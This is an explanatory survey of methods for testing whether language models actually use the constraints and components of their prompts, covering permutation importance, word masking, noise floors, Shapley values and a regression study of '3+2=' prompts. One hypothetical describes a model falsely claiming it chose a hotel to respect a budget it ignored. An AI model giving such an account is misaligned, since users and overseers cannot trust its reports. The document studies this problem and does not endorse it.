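# Whether language models actually use the constraints and components of their prompts

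## What it means for a model to use part of its prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next token is. Prompts for practical work usually have separable components, such as an instruction, a worked example or two, a document to consult, and the question itself. Many also state constraints, which are conditions that the output has to meet. Researchers who study prompts want to know which components an answer depends on. Constraints complicate this because an answer can meet a constraint that had no effect on it.

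Suppose a user asks a model to plan three nights in Lisbon with a hotel bill under $500, and the model picks a hotel that costs $450. When the sentence about the budget is deleted and the request is run again, the model picks the same hotel, perhaps because its training text mentions that hotel more often than any other. The first plan met the budget, but as far as anyone can tell from these two runs, the budget had no effect on the choice of hotel. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this question prominent in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, where they asked whether planning programs take constraints into account or produce "constraint-conforming plans by chance".

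### Compliance and constraint use

Compliance means that the output meets the constraint, for whatever reason. Constraint use means that the output depends on the constraint, so that changing or removing the constraint changes the output as it should. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations. Here they are for the $500 budget.

| | The choice depends on the budget | The choice does not depend on the budget |
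|---|---|---|
| The plan complies | $780 hotel without the budget, $450 hotel with it | $450 hotel either way |
| The plan does not comply | $780 hotel without the budget, $560 hotel with it | $780 hotel either way |

The $560 hotel is easy to forget. The budget lowered the bill by $220, but the plan still failed, so a grader who checks only the total gives it the same mark as a plan that ignored the budget.

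A compliance rate is the share of outputs that meet the constraint, which is the total of the top row of the table. Suppose two models each handle 100 travel requests and stay within budget 90 times. If the prompts had not mentioned a budget, the first model would still have stayed within it 88 times, but the second only 30 times. The budgets therefore made almost no difference to the first model's plans and a large difference to the second's, even though the compliance rates are the same. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about everyday questions where an unstated requirement determines the answer. They call a correct answer "ambiguous evidence" because a model that always favours the cautious option gets the same score as a model whose answer follows the requirement. Models do sometimes meet constraints they haven't been given. In a word game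 that Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave to two models in *Don't Say It!*, between 24.7% and 34.0% of descriptions avoided the forbidden words when the prompt had not mentioned a ban.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If a model stays within budget only because the hotel it usually picks is cheap, its plans will go over budget once that hotel becomes too expensive. A record of 90 good plans out of 100 would not reveal this problem.

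But a perfectly obedient model might also pick the $450 hotel in both runs of the Lisbon example, because a limit of $500 gives it no reason to pick anything else. To find out whether the budget affects the choice, one has to lower the limit to $400 or start from a request where the model's usual choice is too expensive. Li and colleagues use the same principle in their test. They edit one fact in a question so that the right answer reverses, then check whether the model's answer reverses too. Whether a model uses a constraint therefore depends on how it responds across several versions of a prompt, and no single plan can establish it.

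A model's answer can also change by chance. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different hotels on different runs. In one of their tests in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) account for this by drawing several answers from each version of a prompt and counting a change only when the most common answer differs.

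### Permutation importance for tables of data

Statisticians faced a version of this problem well before language models, with programs that predict one value from a table where each row is a case and each column is a feature. Once a model predicts well, people want to know which columns it relies on. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) gave a simple answer for the kind of model it introduced, which pools the votes of many decision trees. For each tree, the method takes the cases left out when growing it, shuffles the values of one column among those cases, and runs them through the tree again. It then measures how much worse the pooled predictions become.

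He tested the method on the voting records of 435 members of Congress, predicting each member's party from yes-or-no votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. When he reran the method using only that vote, the error rate was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, wrote down a general version that works for any fixed prediction model. It needs a loss, which is a number for how wrong the predictions are. Then:

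permutation importance of a column = loss after shuffling the column − loss before shuffling it

(Their main definition divides the two losses. They give the subtraction as an alternative.)

In an invented example, a model predicts the price of a hotel room from two columns, the hotel's star rating and its street number, and it has learned the rule price = 50 × stars.

| Room | Stars | Street number | True price | Prediction | Stars after shuffling | New prediction |
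|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 60 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 140 | 150 | 4 | 200 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 210 | 200 | 3 | 150 |

Before shuffling, the predictions miss by 10, 0, 10 and 10, an average loss of 7.5. After shuffling the stars they miss by 40, 50, 60 and 60, an average of 52.5. The permutation importance of the stars column is 52.5 − 7.5 = 45. The rule doesn't use the street numbers, so shuffling them changes no prediction and their importance is 0.

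This shuffle was mild because it only swapped neighbours. Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one row's value with another row's remaining data, so the result doesn't depend on a single shuffle. The four rooms give twelve pairings, with an average loss of 82.5 and an importance of 75. A score can be negative if the model has a column's effect backwards and predicts better once the column is scrambled.

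Shuffling keeps the values realistic. Every star rating in the shuffled column is one that some hotel has, and each occurs as often as before, so the column loses only its connection with the price. Shuffling also leaves the model unchanged. One could instead delete the column and train a new model without it, but Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the column.

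Importance scores need careful interpretation even for tabular data. In Breiman's diabetes data, the eighth variable had the second-highest importance, but adding it to a random forest that used only the second variable reduced the error from 29.7% to only 29.4%, because the two variables carry some of the same information. Overlapping information causes similar problems in prompts.

### From columns to text

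An experimenter can shuffle the values in a table's column among its rows, but the sentence about the $500 budget appears in a single request, with no other budget sentences to swap it with. The experimenter can create them by writing a hundred requests from one template, then swap the budgets among those requests. However, most prompts come one at a time, and a budget taken from a request about a month in Tokyo may make no sense for three nights in Lisbon.

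An experimenter also cannot simply have the model disregard the sentence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model does not directly provide the probability of a response given a prompt with one token ignored. The model computes probabilities after an unbroken sequence of tokens, so removing one creates a different prompt.

"Permuting" a prompt component has come to mean deleting or replacing it, which researchers call ablation. Some studies keep the name permutation importance, although they permute nothing. Shuffling a useful column in a table raises the loss, but experimenters working with prompts often measure a decrease instead, in the probability of the original answer.

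Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods for explaining models, including permutation tests, all simulate the removal of features. They define each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise a feature's influence. Prompts require a fourth choice, what counts as one feature, because text is not already divided into features as a table is.

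1. The unit removed. It may be a word, a sentence or a whole component. Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, remove single words; Xie and colleagues remove larger parts, such as the question. The choice can decide the result. If a request mentions the $500 limit twice, deleting one mention may change nothing, and each mention then scores zero although the two together settle which hotel the model picks.

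2. The replacement text. The experimenter can leave a gap, insert a mask symbol such as an underscore, write something neutral, or write something that contradicts the original. "Keep the hotel bill under _" still tells the model that there is a limit. "Spend as much as you like" replaces one instruction with its opposite, so the comparison no longer shows what happens when the model has no instruction about money.

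3. The quantity measured. Some studies record the probability of particular tokens in the answer, others a score of the finished text (its length, say), and others whether the task succeeded. These can disagree about the same component. Suppose that deleting the budget lowers the probability of the hotel's name from 0.95 to 0.80. By token probability the budget has a score of 0.15. If the model always takes the most probable name and the hotel is still the favourite, the plan stays the same, and by task success the score is zero.

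4. What the score averages over. It may be repeated answers to one prompt, many user questions or many tasks. If the budget rules out the model's usual hotel in only one request out of twenty, a perfectly obedient model needs to change its choice in just 5% of cases, and the average will look small. The other components matter here too. The simplest procedure removes one component while all the rest stay. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) instead lists alternative texts for each part of the prompt, runs every combination and analyses the results by regression, while Shapley values average a component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added.

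An attribution score is any number for how much one part of the input contributed to the output. It has no fixed meaning until someone states all four. Two studies can both report a score "for the constraint" and measure different things.

Attention weights and gradients are imperfect substitutes for removing part of the prompt and observing the effect. Attention weights govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report that these weights are often unreliable as explanations unless one first trains a method on ablation results to interpret them. The providers of many closed models also do not release them. Gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to tiny changes in the input, also require access to the model's internals and only approximate the effect of removal. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning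 through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) use gradient-based scores for edits to a model's internal activations, but they check those scores by ablating the edits.

### Faithful behaviour and faithful explanation

The word "faithful" has two meanings in this subject. Behaviour is faithful if it depends on the stated constraint in the way the prompt calls for. For example, a tighter budget should lead to a cheaper hotel, and an irrelevant detail should not change the choice. An explanation, whether an attribution score or the model's own account of what it did, is faithful if it matches what caused the output.

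Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect a model's real reasoning, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and kind of input.

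Both senses of "faithful" matter when someone scores a constraint. Suppose a model adds to its Lisbon plan, "I chose this hotel to keep you within your budget," but would have picked the same hotel under any budget. The statement is plausible but false, and a score of zero for the budget is a faithful explanation of unfaithful behaviour. Now suppose a model does follow budgets, and the request states the limit twice. When the experimenter deletes one mention, the plan stays the same and the score is again zero, but here the behaviour is faithful and the score is misleading. Distinguishing the two cases takes further tests, such as deleting both mentions or lowering the limit.

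## Masking the words of a system prompt one at a time

Applications built on language models usually put a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, before the user's message. In March 2024 Hackmann and colleagues adapted permutation importance to system prompts. They replaced one word at a time with an underscore, ran the model again and measured how much the answers changed. This method works on closed models too. It also shows what kind of effect a word has, such as changing the length or topic of the answer, which attention weights don't show because a word can receive a lot of attention without changing either.

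### The score for one word

Breiman's method needs correct answers to compare the predictions with. A developer who runs a chatbot rarely has any, so Hackmann and colleagues measured properties of the chatbot's answers instead. They used word count, Flesch reading-ease (a standard formula that scores easier text higher) and topic similarity. For topic similarity, a separate program turns the answer and the name of a topic into lists of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists.

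Their example is the system prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python".

1. Combine the prompt with a user's question, sample several answers and score each one, for instance by counting its words.
2. Replace "Answer" with an underscore, so that the prompt begins "_ concisely and always", then sample and score the same number of answers.
3. Subtract each new score from the matching original score, ignore minus signs, and average the results. This is the importance of "Answer".
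4. Put "Answer" back, mask "concisely", and continue through all seven words.

As a formula, the importance of word k is

w(k) = (1/NM) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |f(original answer i to question j) − f(masked answer i to question j)|

where f is the property, N is the number of answers per question and M is the number of questions. With three answers to one question, the seven-word prompt takes 24 runs of the model.

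Here are some invented word counts for two of the seven words.

| Masked word | Lengths of three answers | Differences from the unmasked answers | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60, 95, 70 | | |
| "concisely" | 180, 150, 210 | 120, 55, 140 | 105 |
| "and" | 85, 62, 100 | 25, 33, 30 | 29.3 |

Masking "concisely" increases the average answer from 75 words to 180, which suggests that the model was using this constraint. Masking "Python" might leave the length unchanged but make the answers less similar to the topic "Python". A word's importance therefore depends on which property of the answers is measured.

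### Whole suffixes against single words

To check the method, Hackmann and colleagues added suffixes to system prompts. Each suffix had an obvious purpose, and they compared the effect of the whole suffix with the highest score of any word in it. For one set of prompts, GPT-4 wrote three roles (such as "You are a nurse") and three user questions for each of 112 topics. The other set used human-written questions from the SQuAD 2 collection, always with the system prompt "Answer truthfully."

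| Prompts | Suffix | Property measured |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | "Give a detailed answer" | Word count |
| Roles | "Prefer technical terms" | Reading ease |
| Roles | "Focus on how [COMPANY] could help" | Similarity to the company's name |
| SQuAD 2 | "Respond in the form of a long story" | Word count |
| SQuAD 2 | "Explain the answer like I am five" | Reading ease |
| SQuAD 2 | "Describe if there are any relationships to AI research" | Similarity to "AI" |

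They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B with one user question per prompt and three answers per version. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose tokens, to 1, so the models sampled from their unaltered probabilities.

The highest word score correlated positively with the effect of the whole suffix for every combination of data, model, suffix and property, though Hackmann and colleagues say they had too few results to be certain about Llama2-13B. The highest word score was usually larger than the suffix's effect. They had expected this, because one word may lengthen an answer while another shortens it, and the two effects partly cancel in the whole suffix.

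The exception was "Respond in the form of a long story", when Hackmann and colleagues gave it to GPT-3.5 Turbo with SQuAD 2 questions and counted the words in the answers. In most of those cases, the whole suffix had a larger effect than any one word. They suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen the answer and that the model needs the full suffix to produce this effect. The first part seems right, but if the model needed every word, masking any one of them would remove the whole effect, and each word would score as high as the suffix. More likely, either word is enough to produce a fairly long answer. Suppose the answer has 100 words without the suffix, 400 with it, 300 when "long" is missing and 280 when "story" is missing. The two words then score 100 and 120, although the suffix adds 300. Masking both words together would reveal this, and Hackmann and colleagues recommend research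 on masking several words at once.

### Why a useless word scores above zero

In the table of invented word counts, "and" has an importance of 29.3, but masking it lengthened the average answer by only 7.3 words. Most of the score comes from the variation between any two answers sampled at temperature 1. The formula takes absolute values before averaging, so this variation never cancels out.

The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose that masking a word has no effect and that answer lengths are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between two answers then has mean 0 and standard deviation √2 × s. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average size, ignoring the sign, is σ√(2/π). Therefore

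expected score of a useless word = √2 × s × √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

If the lengths of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 30 words, a word that has no effect on length still scores about 34 words on average. Taking more samples brings the score closer to 34 rather than zero.

The floor also makes small effects hard to detect. Under the same assumptions, a word that really changes the average length by 20 words has an expected score of about 37.5, barely higher than that of a word with no effect. A word that changes it by 100 words has an expected score of about 100, so the floor barely changes the scores of words with large effects.

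The results for the suffixes are harder to interpret for the same reason. "Give a detailed answer" has four words. If all four were useless, and the same formula scored the words and the suffix against the same original answers, the five scores would differ only by chance, and one of the words would score highest four times out of five. The word and suffix scores would also be somewhat correlated, because a prompt whose answers vary a lot in length gets high scores for both. A positive correlation is therefore weaker support for the method than it looks, though the suffixes may still have had an effect.

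Permutation importance for tabular data has no such floor. A fitted random forest always gives the same prediction for the same row, and the difference in losses can be negative as well as positive.

### Separating the effect from the noise

The simplest remedy is to run the unmasked prompt twice and apply the formula to the two batches of answers. The result is the floor for that prompt, whatever the distribution of lengths, and a word matters only if its score is clearly above that floor.

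Another remedy is to subtract the average length of the unmasked answers from that of the masked ones and keep the sign. For a useless word, the expected difference is 0. With n answers to each version, the standard error is s√(2/n), so for s = 30 and three answers the 95% interval is about ±48 words, and wider if s is estimated from those few answers. With fifty answers it is about ±12 words, narrow enough to detect a 20-word effect. Differences should be reported for each question, because if they were averaged across questions, a word that lengthens half the answers and shortens the other half would seem to have no effect.

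When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can measure a word's effect without sampling new answers. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) keeps the original answer fixed and measures how much its average log-probability per token changes when a word is removed. The method still ignores the sign of the change, but there is no sampling noise to inflate the scores of words that have no effect. However, it doesn't show what the model would write instead of the original answer.

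Several later studies include controls for noise. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) replaced each word of prompts like "Let's think step-by-step" with synonyms and related words, and also removed it. They reran the original prompt as many times as there were altered versions, then tested statistically whether the alterations changed the answers more than the reruns did. To validate the method, they wrote 20 prompts with a known key word, such as "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, their method ranked the key word first in 90% of these prompts, compared with 60% for LIME, an older method that deletes words at random and fits a linear model to the results.

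Their score still doesn't show whether a word helps or hurts. In "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", the last word had the highest score on two sets of mathematics problems, yet in one of their examples removing it improved the model's accuracy. *PMPO* (2025), which describes a method for improving prompts automatically, is closer to Breiman's approach. The method masks a unit of the prompt and records the signed change in average loss over a dataset, so a harmful unit can get a negative score.

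Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a general test that needs only the text of the answers. They sample a batch of answers to the original prompt and another to the changed prompt. They then compare the similarity among the original answers with the similarity between the original and new answers. To find out how large a gap chance would produce, they pool all the answers and repeatedly shuffle them into two random batches. Researchers had dropped shuffling when they moved from tables to prompts, but this test applies it to the outputs.

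Noise remains a problem for recent models. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested whether reversing the order of the answer labels changes a model's choice more often than rerunning the same prompt does. It did for six of the ten models tested. The difference was not significant for the other four (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3), even though label order had affected their choices in runs without random sampling. A score near the noise floor therefore doesn't rule out a real effect.

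Even a word's score above the floor may partly reflect a reaction that any edit would cause, because masking disturbs the wording and an underscore is not neutral for every model. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender or the writing style in medical cases and asked two Llama models what care the patient needed. Of 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise. But 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text.

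### From token scores to component scores

A developer usually wants to know whether the instruction or the second example matters, and a list of scores for "the" and "of" doesn't help much. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, score every token and then add up the scores within each component:

importance of a component = sum of the importances of its tokens

Dong and colleagues offer several ways to score a token. One uses gradients, and three mask the token and compare the new output with the old by log-probabilities, by meaning or by the number of shared tokens. Comparing meanings worked best overall. That score is 1 minus the similarity of the two outputs, and it needs only their text. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the sampling noise, so a token scores zero if masking it leaves the output unchanged.

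Their label-flip test used a sentence from a film review, followed by an instruction to classify it as positive or negative. They picked whichever of the two components had the higher score and replaced its most important words with random ones. As a control, they replaced its least important words instead. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's label changed, using the scores based on meaning.

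| Model | Most important words replaced | Least important words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 8% |

In the other test, they added the suffix "Give a short answer" to prompts and measured how much the length of the answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the highest token score in the suffix was 0.33 for Llama-2 and 0.20 for GPT-3.5. For the highest token score in the rest of the prompt, it was 0.12 for both models. These correlations are weak, and the gap for GPT-3.5 is small. The method based on log-probabilities did worse on GPT-3.5, at −0.06, probably because OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

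Neither test shows that adding up token scores gives the right score for a component. The label-flip test compares words inside one component, and the suffix test uses the highest token score instead of the sum. Ten developers judged the explanations reasonable in 42 of 50 ratings, which measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The sum of the individual scores can misstate the words' combined effect. If a prompt mentions the same budget twice, each mention can score zero when masked alone because the other remains, so the sum is zero even if the budget affects the output. The sum can also be too large when two parts work only together. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example in which two parts produce an effect of 1 together and 0 otherwise. Removing either part eliminates the whole effect, so each scores 1 and the sum is 2.

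When token scores come from sampled answers and ignore the sign, each token adds its own noise floor, so length also inflates a component's total. With a floor of 34 words, a component of 20 useless tokens would get a total of about 680. Averaging the token scores avoids this. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM toolkit that includes Token Highlighter, a gradient-based method that can average scores this way. But an average can hide a decisive word in a long sentence. If "$500" scores 0.6 and the other 19 tokens of its sentence score 0, the average is 0.03. Masking the whole component at once answers the developer's question more directly and takes one altered prompt instead of twenty.

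### Black-box tools since 2024

ICX360 includes a method called MExGen, which scores large units such as sentences first, then divides some of them into smaller parts and scores those. Hackmann and colleagues had proposed nearly the same approach to reduce the computation needed for long prompts. MExGen can use either probabilities or the text alone. Another method in the toolkit, CELL, searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original.

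Other tools remove several words at a time. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) creates many altered versions of a prompt and measures how far the outputs move from the original. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts this distance from which words were removed, giving more weight to versions closer to the original prompt. Each word's coefficient is its score. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies the same approach to text and image generators. An equation with one coefficient per word can't represent a case like "long story", where the effect of one word depends on whether the other is present.

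Shapley values handle such cases better, because they average a word's effect over all combinations of the other words. If either of two mentions of a budget is enough, each gets half the credit. Each added word doubles the number of combinations, so seven words already have 128. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, therefore estimated the values from random samples. Shapley values should add up to the difference between the result with the full prompt and the result with an empty one, but Naudot and colleagues showed that they may not if the model answers the same combination differently each time. They therefore store one result for each combination and reuse it. The scores then add up, but each stored result may still come from a single random answer, so a useless word can still get a nonzero score.

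Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, cite Hackmann and colleagues but avoid rerunning the language model for each new explanation. They collect prompts and answers from the model and train a network to recognise which prompt sentences and answer sentences belong together. A smaller network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a given part of an answer. They describe this as observational attribution rather than causal modelling, so a high score doesn't show whether the model used a constraint or merely complied with it.

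## Testing every combination of prompt parts on an arithmetic question

Most of the scores described so far are leave-one-out scores, for which the experimenter removes one part of a prompt and keeps the rest. These scores can miss an important rule when the prompt states it twice, as with the budget. Developers may repeat a rule on purpose (studies of planning programs have tried restating constraints), so the size of this error matters.

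### Two copies of one rule

Suppose a developer puts the same rule at the top of a prompt (copy A) and at the bottom (copy B), then measures how often the answers comply.

| Copies in the prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0, although deleting both lowers compliance by 0.7.

Prompt parts can overlap without repeating each other exactly. In *XPrompt*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". A model can guess "doctor" from "patient" and "patient" from "doctor", so removing either word changes the story little. According to the paper, "his" would get the highest score.

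Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a team's winnings among its players, split the 0.7 between copies A and B. Each copy's value is the amount it raises compliance, averaged over the two orders in which the copies can be added to a prompt that has neither. In either order, the first copy added raises compliance by 0.7 and the second adds nothing. Each copy's value is therefore 0.35, and the two values add up to the full 0.7.

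For n components, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of components that excludes i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v is the measured outcome, such as the compliance rate. The fraction is the probability that exactly the components in S come before i in a random order. For copy A, S is either empty or contains only B. Each case has weight ½, so φ(A) = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35.

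But you can't tell from the value 0.35 that the copies overlap. In each row of the next table, compliance is 0.2 with neither part and 0.9 with both.

| How the parts combine | Gain from adding A alone | Loss from deleting A when B stays | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| The effects add up | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

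A developer who wants to shorten the prompt needs to know which row applies, since deleting A may cost nothing or everything.

Leave-one-out scores for n components require n + 1 versions of the prompt. Exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ versions, which is 1,024 for ten components and more than a million for twenty. If the outcome is measured from sampled answers, each version requires several model calls.

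A linear surrogate model, like the one in gSMILE, can be cheaper:

predicted outcome = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if its component is in the prompt and 0 if not, and each b is a number that the researcher estimates from the results. The intercept, b₀, is the prediction for a prompt with none of the components. An ordinary fit needs at least n + 1 versions of the prompt. Fitting the equation to all four versions in the example gives

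predicted compliance = 0.375 + 0.35A + 0.35B

The coefficients equal the Shapley values here, but the predictions are poor. The equation gives 0.375 with neither copy, 0.725 with one and 1.075 with both, and no compliance rate can exceed 1. Every prediction is off by 0.175, yet the equation explains two-thirds of the variance (an R-squared of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect fit). Adding an interaction term, which counts only when both copies are present, makes it exact:

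compliance = 0.2 + 0.7A + 0.7B − 0.7AB

The negative interaction shows the overlap between A and B. Their coefficients now give the effect of adding one copy when the other is absent.

### 8,192 prompts around "3+2="

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, March 2026) reports an experiment small enough to test every combination of prompt parts. The experiment used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Each prompt ended with "3+2=", and the correct continuation was "5".

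An instruction could come first. There were seven to choose from, counting a lone underscore as an instruction, and each prompt had one of them or none. Ten solved sums followed, five right and five wrong, and each could be present or absent. That makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The outcome was a ratio:

outcome = probability of "5" after the prompt / probability of "5" after "3+2=" alone

After the bare question, "5" had a probability of 0.38 on Mistral-7B and 0.22 on GPT-OSS-20B. Lauziere and colleagues read these probabilities directly, which avoids the noise floor of sampled answers. An outcome of 2 on GPT-OSS-20B means a probability of 0.44, twice that after the bare question. The average outcome was 1.05 for Mistral-7B and 2.36 for GPT-OSS-20B.

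They then fitted a linear surrogate with 17 coefficients and an intercept. Its adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of coefficients, was 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Component | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 3.324 | 1.604 |
| An underscore | −0.231 | −0.020 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | −3.057 | 0.045 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | −2.929 | 0.069 |
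| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | 0.130 | 0.176 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.069 | 0.134 |
| "To do subtraction, subtract the two numbers." | −0.774 | −0.037 |
| "To do subtraction, add the two numbers." | −0.144 | 0.053 |
| 0+1=1 | 0.538 | −0.033 |
| 1+4=5 | 0.343 | 0.111 |
| 1+1=2 | 0.210 | 0.033 |
| 1+2=3 | 0.153 | 0.062 |
| 2+3=5 | 0.127 | 0.228 |
| 4+3=5 | −0.085 | −0.093 |
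| 2+2=3 | −0.144 | −0.586 |
| 1+2=4 | −0.277 | −0.270 |
| 1+0=2 | −0.305 | −0.214 |
| 1+3=2 | −0.745 | −0.450 |

All five wrong sums lowered the probability of "5" on both models. On Mistral-7B, "2+2=3" had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 22 percentage points (0.586 × 0.38).

The models may have been copying digits as well as learning from the sums. For both models, the least harmful wrong sum was "4+3=5", which ends in the digit the model is supposed to produce. The two correct sums that helped Mistral-7B most also end in 5. But copying can't fully explain the results, because the most helpful sum for GPT-OSS-20B was "0+1=1".

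The instruction "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" is the closest the experiment comes to a constraint that changes the right answer. A model that followed it would answer "1" and give "5" a lower probability. But the instruction's coefficient is positive on both models, and on Mistral-7B it is nearly as high as the correct instruction's. On average, then, neither model followed this instruction.

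On GPT-OSS-20B, "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered the probability of "5" by about 67 percentage points, and "Ignore what I say next" lowered it by almost as much. Both instructions address the model conversationally but otherwise have little in common. Perhaps they make the model more likely to begin with a sentence than with a digit. The experiment measures only the first token, so the response "The answer is 5" would count as a failure.

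The underscore lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by about 5 percentage points (p < 0.0001), while its much smaller effect on Mistral-7B was not significant. These p-values are hard to interpret because the 8,192 prompts are the complete set rather than a sample, and the probabilities contain no sampling error. The regression treats the interactions missing from its equation as random error.

### Interactions between wrong examples

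Lauziere and colleagues next allowed interactions among two, three or four of the solved sums. One procedure started with single components and added only statistically significant interactions. Adjusted R-squared rose to 0.861 for Mistral-7B but only to 0.779 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Nearly all the pairs that the procedure kept contained at least one wrong sum, with 18 of 19 for Mistral-7B and 20 of 21 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is partly expected, since 35 of the 45 possible pairs contain one. The sign of the interaction is more informative. It was usually positive when both sums were wrong, so together they did less damage than expected from their separate effects. For "1+0=2" and "2+2=3" on Mistral-7B, the interaction was 0.574. The effects of wrong sums thus overlap much as those of two copies of a rule do, but the shared effect is harmful.

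For GPT-OSS-20B, 7 of 9 pairs of wrong sums had a positive interaction. The paper reports 11 of 14 for Mistral-7B, which can't be correct as described, because five wrong sums form only ten pairs.

None of these terms combined an instruction with a solved sum. Such combinations may account for much of the remaining variation for GPT-OSS-20B. For example, a few solved sums might offset the harm from the instruction "Pretend you're a math expert".

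### Checking the equation at the bare question

For the bare question, the outcome is 1.0 by definition, since the ratio divides a probability by itself. The equation instead predicts the intercept, which is 1.604 for Mistral-7B and 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B. As probabilities, these predictions are 0.61 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for GPT-OSS-20B, while the true values are 0.38 and 0.22, respectively.

The equation also makes impossible predictions. For GPT-OSS-20B with "Pretend you're a math expert" and the five wrong sums, it gives 3.324 − 3.057 − 1.556 = −1.289, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. R-squared can be fairly high despite such failures because most of the prompts are similar in length. Of the 1,024 possible selections of solved sums, 672 contain four, five or six, and only 11 contain one or none.

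The error affects how the coefficients are read. Lauziere and colleagues treat the intercept as the outcome for the bare question, so they describe the effect of "2+2=3" on Mistral-7B as a drop of 36.5%. The drop from the actual outcome for the bare question is 58.6%.

They also add up each model's coefficients, get a negative total, and conclude that the components hindered both models more than they helped. For GPT-OSS-20B, that conclusion conflicts with the average outcome of 2.36, more than double the outcome for the bare question. The total includes the coefficients for all seven instructions, although no prompt contains more than one.

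The individual coefficients also don't show the joint effect of the solved sums. For GPT-OSS-20B without an instruction, adding a mixture of right and wrong sums more than tripled the probability of "5" on average, although the ten sum coefficients total only −0.185. Each sum is present in half the prompts, so the average outcome is the intercept plus half that total, or 3.324 − 0.093 = 3.23. That is a probability of about 0.71, compared with 0.22 for the bare question.

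A single sum may be enough to show the model that a digit comes straight after the equals sign. Further sums would then be redundant, which would explain this result. The outcomes for the ten prompts with one sum and no instruction would settle whether one sum is enough.

### What agreement with Shapley values can validate

Lauziere and colleagues checked their coefficients against Shapley values, which they adjusted because two instructions can't appear together. The correlation was 0.969 for Mistral-7B and 0.997 for GPT-OSS-20B, which they think validates the regression.

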